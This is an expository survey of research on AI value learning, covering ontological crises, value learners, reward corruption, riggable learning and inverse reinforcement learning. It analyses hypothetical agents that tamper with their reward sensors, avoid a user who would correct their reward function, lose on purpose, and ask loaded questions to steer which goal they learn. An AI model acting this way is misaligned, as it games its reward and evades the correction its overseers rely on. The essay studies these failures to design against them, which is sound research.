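In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to percepts, whose format never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for what they care about in it.

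His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Let $O_0$ be the old model, with utility $U_0$, and $O_1$ the new one. The agent looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new state $s$, the probability that it corresponds to each old state $s'$. The new utility is the average

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\; U_0(s').$$

To find $\phi$, the agent also needs a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the two models' predictions of how action $x$ changes the state. A good pair of maps satisfies

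$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x \quad\text{and}\quad \phi\, T_1^x\, \phi^{-1} \approx T_0^x.$$

The first condition means the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as it would by using the new model directly. The second is the same test in the other direction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures the errors with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total error.

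He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best result from ten runs of the search, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the middle position is split about equally between the two inner positions of the old corridor. The same map can translate other goals too:

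| Goal in the old corridor | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand one step from the right end | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is de Blanc's example and matches common sense. In the second row, the agent gets full utility one step from the end and about half in the middle. This is at least a reasonable reading of the old goal.

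De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same. The search also found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, so an agent that ran it only once might get a worse translation of its goal.

The two-button example shows another limit of de Blanc's criterion. Suppose the old model has only the states "no diamond" and "diamond", and both buttons lead to "diamond". The agent then learns that button B leads to a third state, a photograph that produces the same camera image as a diamond. The criterion matches this state with "diamond", because "no diamond" would predict the wrong image, so the photograph gets the full utility of a diamond. The designers meant a real diamond, but the old model didn't distinguish a real diamond from a photograph, and the criterion compares only how states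 change and what the sensors show.

*What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls de Blanc's paper a preliminary attempt and lists what is still missing, including a way to tell harmless changes of model from harmful ones. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is a set of problems of differing difficulty. A large group of them concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides the world. The corridor example is a granularity problem, since the new model only divides the same space into more positions. The change from classical to quantum physics is probably harder because, as de Blanc notes, a quantum model may not refer to atoms at all.

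### Finding the concept again

Soares suggests that the agent keep the evidence for what its designers meant, rather than a fixed rule for counting diamonds. It would store its labelled examples of diamonds and, whenever it found a better model, work out again what the labels refer to. He considers this promising but far from a formal proposal. He thinks it will probably require models with several levels of detail, because people rarely describe their goals in terms of atoms. In Arbital's example, an agent with such a model would reason about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Nobody has proposed a formal theory of probability for such models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

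Such models would also matter well before an agent discovered new physics, because an agent could lose track of its goal just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Arbital also suggests limiting the hypotheses to a form that people can read but that can still describe almost anything. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a model that lists variables and how they affect one another from one step to the next. A goal could then refer to "whatever caused these pictures of diamonds", whereas an arbitrary program may have no identifiable part that matches this description. But the network might make its predictions by simulating some other, unreadable program. The word "caused" is also ambiguous, since the diamond, the light reflected from it and the signal in the camera all helped to cause the pictures. If the agent took the cause to be the camera signal, it would again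 want images rather than diamonds.

The agent could ask its programmers when it was unsure, provided it could still find them in its new model. Some of its questions would be about values as well as facts. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. An agent that has just discovered neutrons has to decide whether diamonds made with carbon-14 count, and its old goal doesn't settle this. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know which parts of a human mind it shares.

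A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the problem arises only from the diamond example, which leads people to write the goal directly into a model of the world. The commenter considers that approach a dead end anyway, and argues that an agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same method after its model of physics changed. Its beliefs about who the programmers are would then adjust along with its other beliefs.

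This is a good argument against fixed rules like counting 6s, and it fits well with Soares's suggestion of reinterpreting the examples. The commenter still accepts that getting an agent to care about the real world is a problem. Even if an agent learns the meaning of "diamond" from experience, $q_1$ and $q_2$ still have identical percepts. The agent can prefer the real diamond only if it already treats its percepts as evidence about something else that it values.

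## Can an agent treat reward as evidence about an unknown goal?

Designers who cannot write down a goal exactly could build an agent that is unsure of its goal and learns about it. Dewey (2011) proposed such an agent, called a value learner, in *Learning What to Value*. The agent starts with many candidate goals and uses its experience to judge which is right. It can then treat a reward or a spoken answer as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal itself.

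*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the difference between a reinforcement learner and a value learner with an agent that hears its owner say "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to get the owner to say the word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat the word as a clue to what the owner values. The value learner might do something it doesn't expect the owner to call friendly, if the clues so far support it.

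### Dewey's choice rule

The designer gives the agent a pool $\mathcal U$ of utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every complete history. The designer also supplies a rule $P(u \mid h)$ for how probable each function $u$ is, given a history $h$. In cycle $k$, after the history $h_{<k}$, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k},\, a_k) \sum_{u \in \mathcal U} P(u \mid h)\; u(h)$$

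The first probability is how likely the agent thinks a given history is if it takes $a_k$ now and keeps choosing by the same rule. The inner sum is the value of that history, averaged over the candidate functions. Each function is weighted by the probability it would have after all the evidence in that history.

Suppose a cleaning robot finds a pile of papers on the floor. Under the utility function $u_1$ the owner wants them thrown out, and under $u_2$ the owner wants them kept. The robot gives each function a probability of 1/2. Shelving the papers is worth only 0.6 under $u_2$, because the robot will put some of them in the wrong order.

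| | Value under $u_1$ | Value under $u_2$ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw out | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shelve | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The robot can also ask the owner first, which reduces the value by 0.1. If the rule treats the answer as conclusive, the robot expects to throw the papers out half the time, for a value of 1, and to shelve them half the time, for a value of 0.6. Asking is therefore worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.7$, so the robot asks without having to be programmed to be curious about its owner's wishes.

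This depends on the robot using its later probabilities. If it judged every outcome by its present beliefs, it would value throwing out at 0.5 and shelving at 0.4, whatever the owner said. Asking would then be worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.35$, so the robot would throw the papers out at once. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent might remove its own ability to learn so that its later selves would keep pursuing its present goal.

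*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar conflict on a grid. The agent's reward function mistakenly favors rocks over diamonds, and the agent can have it corrected by visiting a user. An agent that judges the future by its current function, and foresees how the correction would change its behavior, stays away from the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always keep its current function has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the correction. Dewey's agent has a reason to seek the correction if its rule counts the correction as evidence.

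### What the designer still has to supply

For any complete history, the inner sum in Dewey's formula is a single number:

$$\bar u(h) = \sum_{u \in \mathcal U} P(u \mid h)\; u(h)$$

A value learner is therefore a utility-based AIXI whose one fixed goal is $\bar u$. The weight it gives each candidate function changes with experience, according to a fixed rule that the designer has to write before the agent's first action.

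The rule may be easier to write than a value for every possible condition of a room, but a mistake in it can be serious. Suppose the robot waits until the owner is on the phone and asks, "These old papers can go, can't they?" The owner always says yes. If the rule treats any yes as conclusive evidence for $u_1$, the loaded question is worth $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, more than the 0.7 from a fair question, so the robot asks the loaded one. If the rule treats the answer to a loaded question as no evidence, asking it is worth only $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, and the robot asks the fair question.

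The robot can't learn from observation which of these rules is right. Both are compatible with the prediction that the owner will say yes, so hearing the yes favors neither. If the owner later shouts at the robot, the designer's rule also has to determine what shouting is evidence of. *Reward Tampering Problems* makes the general point in terms of the likelihood, the probability of each piece of feedback if a given goal is the right one. The agent never observes the right goal, so it can't learn from data how feedback relates to that goal, and the designer has to specify the relation.

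Other ways of learning goals don't avoid this. A question-and-answer session, a cooperative learning algorithm and learning from human behavior all end with a probability for each candidate reward function, given the history, according to the forum post *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*. Each of these methods therefore defines a rule like Dewey's, whether or not its designers have written one down.

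### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter propose a specific rule in which the evidence is the reward signal. They call the approach value reinforcement learning, and they study it in a setting where the agent takes one action and receives one reward:

1. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a state of the world $s$. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors.
2. A person or program with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and issues an inner reward, $\check r = u^*(s)$.
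3. The sensors turn this into the observed reward, $r = d_s(\check r)$. The self-delusion function $d_s$ leaves the number unchanged if the sensors are honest. If the agent has fixed its sensors at 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the inner reward was.
4. The agent receives $r$ and drops every candidate utility function that gives the state $s$ a different value.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ covers what will happen, so $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the reward $r$ then arrives through whatever sensors the agent has. $C$ covers what is valuable, so $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function. Adding up $C(u)$ for all the functions that give $s$ the value $r$ yields $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that $s$ is really worth $r$. The value of an action is

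$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\; C(u \mid s, r)$$

#### Why evidence alone changes nothing

This agent is meant to maximise $u$, not $r$, but Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint it behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. Once the agent has seen the reward $r$ in state $s$, every remaining utility function gives $s$ the value $r$. The expected utility is then $r$, so $V(a)$ reduces to the expected reward.

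In their example, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. The candidate functions $u_1$ and $u_2$ both give the neutral position a value of 0, but $u_1$ gives losing a value of −1 and $u_2$ gives it a value of 1. The agent correctly thinks that $u_1$ is more likely, with $C(u_1) = 2/3$ and $C(u_2) = 1/3$. Yet its best plan is to lose on purpose and make its sensors always report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss rules out $u_1$, so the agent would conclude that its designers wanted it to lose, and the plan has a value of 1.

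#### The constraint and the theorem

Everitt and Hutter remove this incentive by restricting the agent's choice of actions. An action is "consistency preserving" if, in every state $s$ that it might lead to, the two beliefs about reward agree:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

If the chess agent loses with accurate sensors, the probability of a reward of −1 is 2/3 and the probability of a reward of 1 is 1/3 under both $B$ and $C$. If it sets its sensors to always report 1, the probability of a reward of 1 becomes 1 under $B$ but stays at 1/3 under $C$, and this mismatch rules out the action.

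The theorem is that for every permitted action,

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,u} B(s \mid a)\; C(u)\; u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the value of an action, so the agent can't raise that value by manipulating the reward. This follows because, when $B(r \mid s)$ equals $C(r \mid s)$, averaging the later beliefs $C(u \mid s, r)$ over the possible rewards gives back the prior $C(u)$. Losing is now worth $\tfrac23 \cdot (-1) + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = -\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

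The idea behind the constraint comes from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), which examines when a value-learning agent has a motive to steer which values it learns. An agent may expect to learn something from a reward, but it shouldn't be able to predict which way its beliefs about value will move. In the papers' example, a fair question leaves the average probability of $u_1$ at 1/2, while the loaded question raises it to 1.

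The theorem only removes the agent's reason to delude itself, and the constraint doesn't rule out every delusion. In the neutral position both functions predict a reward of 0, so the constraint permits sensors fixed at 0. Everitt and Hutter also list this delusion as permitted after a loss, but their definition rules it out there because $C$ gives a reward of 0 no probability in that state.

They also tested the design on a toy problem with 20 states. Each state combined one of five world conditions with one of four sensor conditions: accurate, sign reversed, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose sensors fixed at 3, the highest possible reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with accurate sensors.

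#### What must be known in advance

The designer doesn't have to list the actions that would tamper with the sensors, or find the sensors in the agent's model of the world. But the result needs several other things:

- The true utility function is among the candidates, and the designer has given them prior probabilities.
- $B$ and $C$ agree in every state with honest sensors. If they don't, the constraint may forbid harmless actions or allow harmful ones.
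- The agent has at least one permitted action.
- Sensors become deluded only when the agent deliberately makes them so.
- No candidate function with much weight values the reading on the sensors itself. Evidence can never rule out such a function, because it agrees with every observed reward, honest or not.

Everitt and Hutter suggest a way to meet the second condition. The designer finds a few states in which the sensors are certainly accurate, looks up the rewards the agent expects there, and solves linear equations for $C(u)$. In the toy problem, with ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. For a universal agent, the set of candidates would be infinite. They leave open whether a universal prior over environments and another over utility functions would agree closely enough.

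Everitt and Hutter's proposal adds to Dewey's a definite rule and a check that the agent isn't choosing its own evidence. But the agent acts only once and receives its only reward afterward, so it can't use what it learns from that reward. In the theorem, the agent acts on its prior $C(u)$. The robot that asks about the papers and then acts on the answer needs at least two steps, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions to later work.

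### When the reward channel is wrong from the start

Sensors also fail without the agent tampering with them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and so receives the maximum reward. They also count badly designed rewards as corrupt. For example, an agent trained on a boat racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

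In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two may differ in any state. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across all the environments it considers possible.

#### The no-free-lunch theorem

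If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another where a true reward of $x$ becomes $1 - x$ and a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't distinguish the two, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards in the pair add up to 1.

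Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes. The shower may really be worth 0 and the cakes 0.8, or the shower may be worth 1 and the cakes 0.2.

| Policy | Regret if the shower reading is false | Regret if the cake reading is false | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always bake | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Half of each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

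Splitting the time halves the worst case, and no policy can do better within this pair. Doing better therefore requires an assumption about how observed rewards relate to true ones. Dewey's design puts that assumption in the rule $P(u \mid h)$.

Modest assumptions about the environment aren't enough to guarantee low regret. Everitt and colleagues next suppose that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. They then consider a value learner, which maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. In some classes of environments that meet these conditions, its worst-case regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, as bad as the regret of an agent that maximises observed reward.

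The value learner fails because the rewards it has seen lead it to prefer a particular state, and that state is corrupt in one of the possible environments. This is a worst-case result. No agent would collect more true reward on average over the value learner's own beliefs, so a designer who trusts those beliefs has less reason to worry. But the result shows that treating rewards as evidence is not enough to make an agent safe from corrupt ones.

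#### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the shower corrupts the reward signal, all the agent's evidence about the shower is corrupted, and it has no other evidence to check it against. Everitt and colleagues therefore study "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone while it is in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

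Suppose two rooms each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and the signal is corrupt in at most one of them. An ordinary agent receives 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but if one reading is false, they could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent is instead told in both rooms that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, both values must be correct, because a wrong value would mean that both rooms were corrupt.

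The general theorem assumes that at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states. With $2q + 1$ observations, at most $q$ are false, so the majority is right. Under the same conditions, the value learner's regret per step goes to zero.

Everitt and colleagues think two sources of feedback could realistically meet these conditions. One is stories, which an agent can hear in many places and which can describe almost any situation. The other is careful evaluation by a supervisor after the agent has returned to a laboratory where nothing corrupts the signal. Inferring reward from people's behavior is a borderline case, because an action mostly gives information about states close to the one where it happens.

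This partly solves the problem with Dewey's rule, because the designer only needs to know roughly how many states produce false readings, not which readings are false. But the theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. If every storyteller has the same wrong opinion of showers, hearing more stories won't correct it. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption never changes. An agent inside a delusion box of its own making would violate both assumptions.

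#### The experiments

If an agent can't get feedback of this kind, it can rely less on the highest observed reward. A "quantilising" agent explores, lists all the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the favorable conditions above, with at most 0.1% of states corrupt, its regret per step is at most about 0.06.

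Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. It had one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles, each truly worth 0.9. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each.

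| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 in all three settings, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better with several goal tiles, but its results varied a lot between runs, since a run that settled on the corrupt tile got almost no true reward. With one goal tile, an even chance of settling on the goal tile or the corrupt tile would give an average of 0.45. The agent got less than that, and far less with $\delta = 0.8$.

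None of these agents treats reward as evidence about something else. The experiments support choosing less greedily when rewards may be corrupt, but they don't test value learning or decoupled feedback.

### When an agent steers what it learns

When the robot asks its loaded question, the owner really does say yes and the robot hears it correctly, so the problem isn't a broken sensor. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. It uses an objective with the same form as Dewey's, with reward functions $R$ that assign a number to each complete history.

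The main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The answer from the first parent asked settles the question. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor".

#### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that the agent learns about its goal just by learning which environment it is in:

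$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\; P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might learn, is the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\; R \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

This condition must also hold from every point partway through a history. Otherwise, the process is riggable, and the agent can push its learning toward a goal it prefers.

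The same rule about parents can have any of these properties, depending on what the child believes about them:

- If the parents certainly agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whomever the child asks. But the child can still influence it. When the parents disagree, the right career depends on which of them the child asked.
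- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child chooses a career by choosing a parent.

In the riggable case, suppose asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions. The child asks her anyway and gets $10 - 1 = 9$, compared with 1 for asking the father. By the standard of either career, asking the mother was the worse choice.

#### The main theorems

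Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behavior. But the matching process may need strange goals, one of which, for the independent parents, is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

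They also prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. That is, it never chooses a policy that is sure to do worse than some alternative under every reward function it might learn. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

An unriggable learning process can still be untrustworthy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it will play one side but aim for the other to win. The two possible goals, "white wins" and "black wins", each still have a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

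Everitt and Hutter's constraint leaves a similar gap. If their chess agent gave $u_1$ and $u_2$ a probability of 1/2 each, sensors that swapped rewards of 1 and −1 would pass the test after a loss, even though the agent would learn the opposite of the truth from them. Their agent can't exploit this because it takes no later action, but an agent with a longer life might.

### Goals that the agent's actions cannot change

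Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever it would have learned by following that policy. They compare three ways of telling an agent that its goal is in an envelope. If the goal is what somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal is what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, writing in it doesn't change the goal.

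This "counterfactual" agent was tested on a grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was whichever one she would name. The counterfactual agent and the standard agent both learned by Q-learning. The standard agent's estimated reward is calculated from the goal it has learned, and its true reward is calculated from the mother's answer.

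| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
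| They agree, but on what is unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only once she has given it, so the agent wastes four moves to get it. In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it asks neither, its rule leaves the two careers equally likely. It takes the money for a nominal value of $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Dewey's formula permits both kinds of behavior because it doesn't require $P(u \mid h)$ to reflect what the agent could already predict.

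The counterfactual agent scores well partly because its designers built it around the mother's answer and also defined that answer as correct. The construction prevents the agent from steering the learning process, but someone still has to choose the default policy and know that it leads to a good source. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Defining these terms raises the same ontology identification problem as defining "diamond".

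The 2021 revision of *Reward Tampering Problems* takes up these results and compares the counterfactual approach with "direct learning", in which the agent treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward function. It finds that either agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. The direct learner wants information about the intended goal, while the counterfactual agent wants information about what the feedback would have been under the default policy. This assumes, among other things, that the feedback has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Even then, the remaining incentive can be harmful, since an agent that wants better information about its user's preferences might interrogate the user by force.

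Direct learning needs the likelihood, which the agent can't learn from observation. The counterfactual approach can avoid this problem if the agent can learn how people produce feedback, since it then only needs to predict what they would have said. But both agents may disregard a genuine correction. A direct learner with a mistaken likelihood can dismiss the correction as uninformative, and a counterfactual agent can ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy, even if they are responding to something the agent has just done.

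## Can the goal be inferred from what people do?

A direct learner needs to know how people's feedback depends on what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a similar assumption about their ordinary behavior. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the best behavior. IRL observes what a person does, assumes how her behavior depends on her goal, and works out which reward functions could have produced it. She doesn't have to write her goal down or hand out rewards.

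### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Suppose a household robot observes its owner every night at eleven. She can watch another episode of a series or go to bed, and she always watches the episode. If the robot assumes that she does what is best for her, it learns that

$$R(\text{episode}) \ge R(\text{bed})$$

and nothing more. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit, and so do 100 and 0, or −5 and −6. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because someone who values everything equally can't choose wrongly. A reward that is zero everywhere would fit whatever she did.

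*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy. It describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and suggests picking the one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this heuristic gives the episode a reward of 1 and bed a reward of −1. That rules out the zero reward, but the robot would infer that the owner has the strongest possible preference when it has only seen which option she takes.

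More varied observations narrow the set of possible goals. If the owner goes to bed at eleven before an early meeting, the robot learns something about how much sleep is worth to her. Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever its choice surprises her, she demonstrates what she would have done, and the agent tries to keep the number of surprises low.

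### What noisy choices reveal

Many IRL methods assume that people are "noisily rational", so that better options are more likely but not certain. For a single choice, the usual formula is

$$\frac{P(\text{episode})}{P(\text{bed})} = e^{R(\text{episode}) - R(\text{bed})}.$$

If the owner watches on 73% of nights, the difference in reward is about 1, and if she watches on 95%, it is about 3. The robot can infer how strong her preference is only because she sometimes chooses otherwise. It still has to know how noisy her choices are, since the same percentages imply a difference twice as large if her choices are half as sensitive to reward.

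Choices with later consequences bring back some of the ambiguity. An episode tonight may leave her tired tomorrow. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $V(s)$ be the value of being in that state, and let $s'$ be the next state. For a noisily rational planner with discount $\gamma$,

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

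The robot can observe a person's policy $\pi$ but not her value function $V$, and every choice of $V$ gives a reward function that fits her behavior. For example, she might receive extra reward for becoming tired and lose the same amount, adjusted for the discount, the next day. The two cancel, so her behavior stays the same. But if the robot attributes the extra reward to watching television, it will still count that reward at weekends, when she can sleep late and watching doesn't make her tired.

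Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterise all the rewards consistent with such a planner's behaviour. They resolve the ambiguity among these rewards by using demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Observing the owner on both weekdays and weekends provides some of the variation needed.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead builds on methods that fix the reward of one "anchor" action. If going to bed always has a reward of 0, the formula above becomes a linear equation for $V$. The method first estimates how often the person takes each action, then solves that equation by regression. In the simplest case, nothing carries over to the next day. If she watches an episode on 80% of nights, its reward is then $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

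The anchor makes the answer unique, but the designer chose the anchor. According to the paper, if people don't choose in the assumed way, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the reward they actually have.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

These methods all start from a model of how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a machine could learn that model along with the reward.

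In this model, a person has a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her biases and mistakes as well as her skill. A pair $(p, R)$ fits her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The machine knows $\pi$ completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help.

At least four pairs fit the owner who stays up:

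| Split | Planner | Reward | What a robot serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Start the next episode |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Switch the television off |
| Indifferent | Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Anything |
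| Intended | Gives too much weight to the present | Values both episodes and sleep | Perhaps remind her at ten |

A short theorem shows that behavior alone can't rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) connects the two, because an indifferent planner produces the same policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, by the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards, a machine inferring the reward from behavior can't guarantee less than half the worst possible regret.

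In other fields, a preference for simple hypotheses overcomes results like this, and universal agents have that preference built into their prior. But the main theorem is that simplicity doesn't select the intended split here.

#### The proof

Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. The proof has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy, since a program only has to run $p$ on $R$. A description of the pair is therefore nearly a description of $\pi$ as well.
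2. A few lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, the code ignores its input and returns $\pi$. For the rational pair, it gives a reward of 1 when an action matches $\pi$ and then picks the action with the highest reward.
3. Applying both steps to the simplest pair that fits, $(p^*, R^*)$, gives

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p^*, R^*) + c,$$

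where $c$ is the length of those few lines.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and $c$ is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

A similar argument applies directly to the intended split. The negative of a planner $p$ is the planner $-p$ with $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so for every split there is another in which the person wants exactly the opposite and always acts against that desire. The two differ in length by at most a few lines of code.

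The theorem assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like these are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the intended split in one symbol, but they would have to know the split first. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures of them, such as one that is indifferent in half of all situations and rational in the rest.

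#### How much does this prove?

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is much longer, and they support this with informal arguments. An exact account of human bias contains a great deal of detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behavior.

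These arguments show that the intended pair is complicated, but so is the policy. If people really do work roughly as planners with goals, the intended pair could still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The constant $c$ would then matter a lot, because a pair 100 bits longer would have a negligible share of a universal prior.

The conjecture is still plausible. The shortest program that predicts a person may be a compressed account of her brain, with no part labelled "reward", and adding that label would take extra bits. The twins are harder to tell apart by simplicity, because a program that minimises costs need not be any longer than one that maximises rewards. They also predict the same behaviour, so no observation can change their relative weights.

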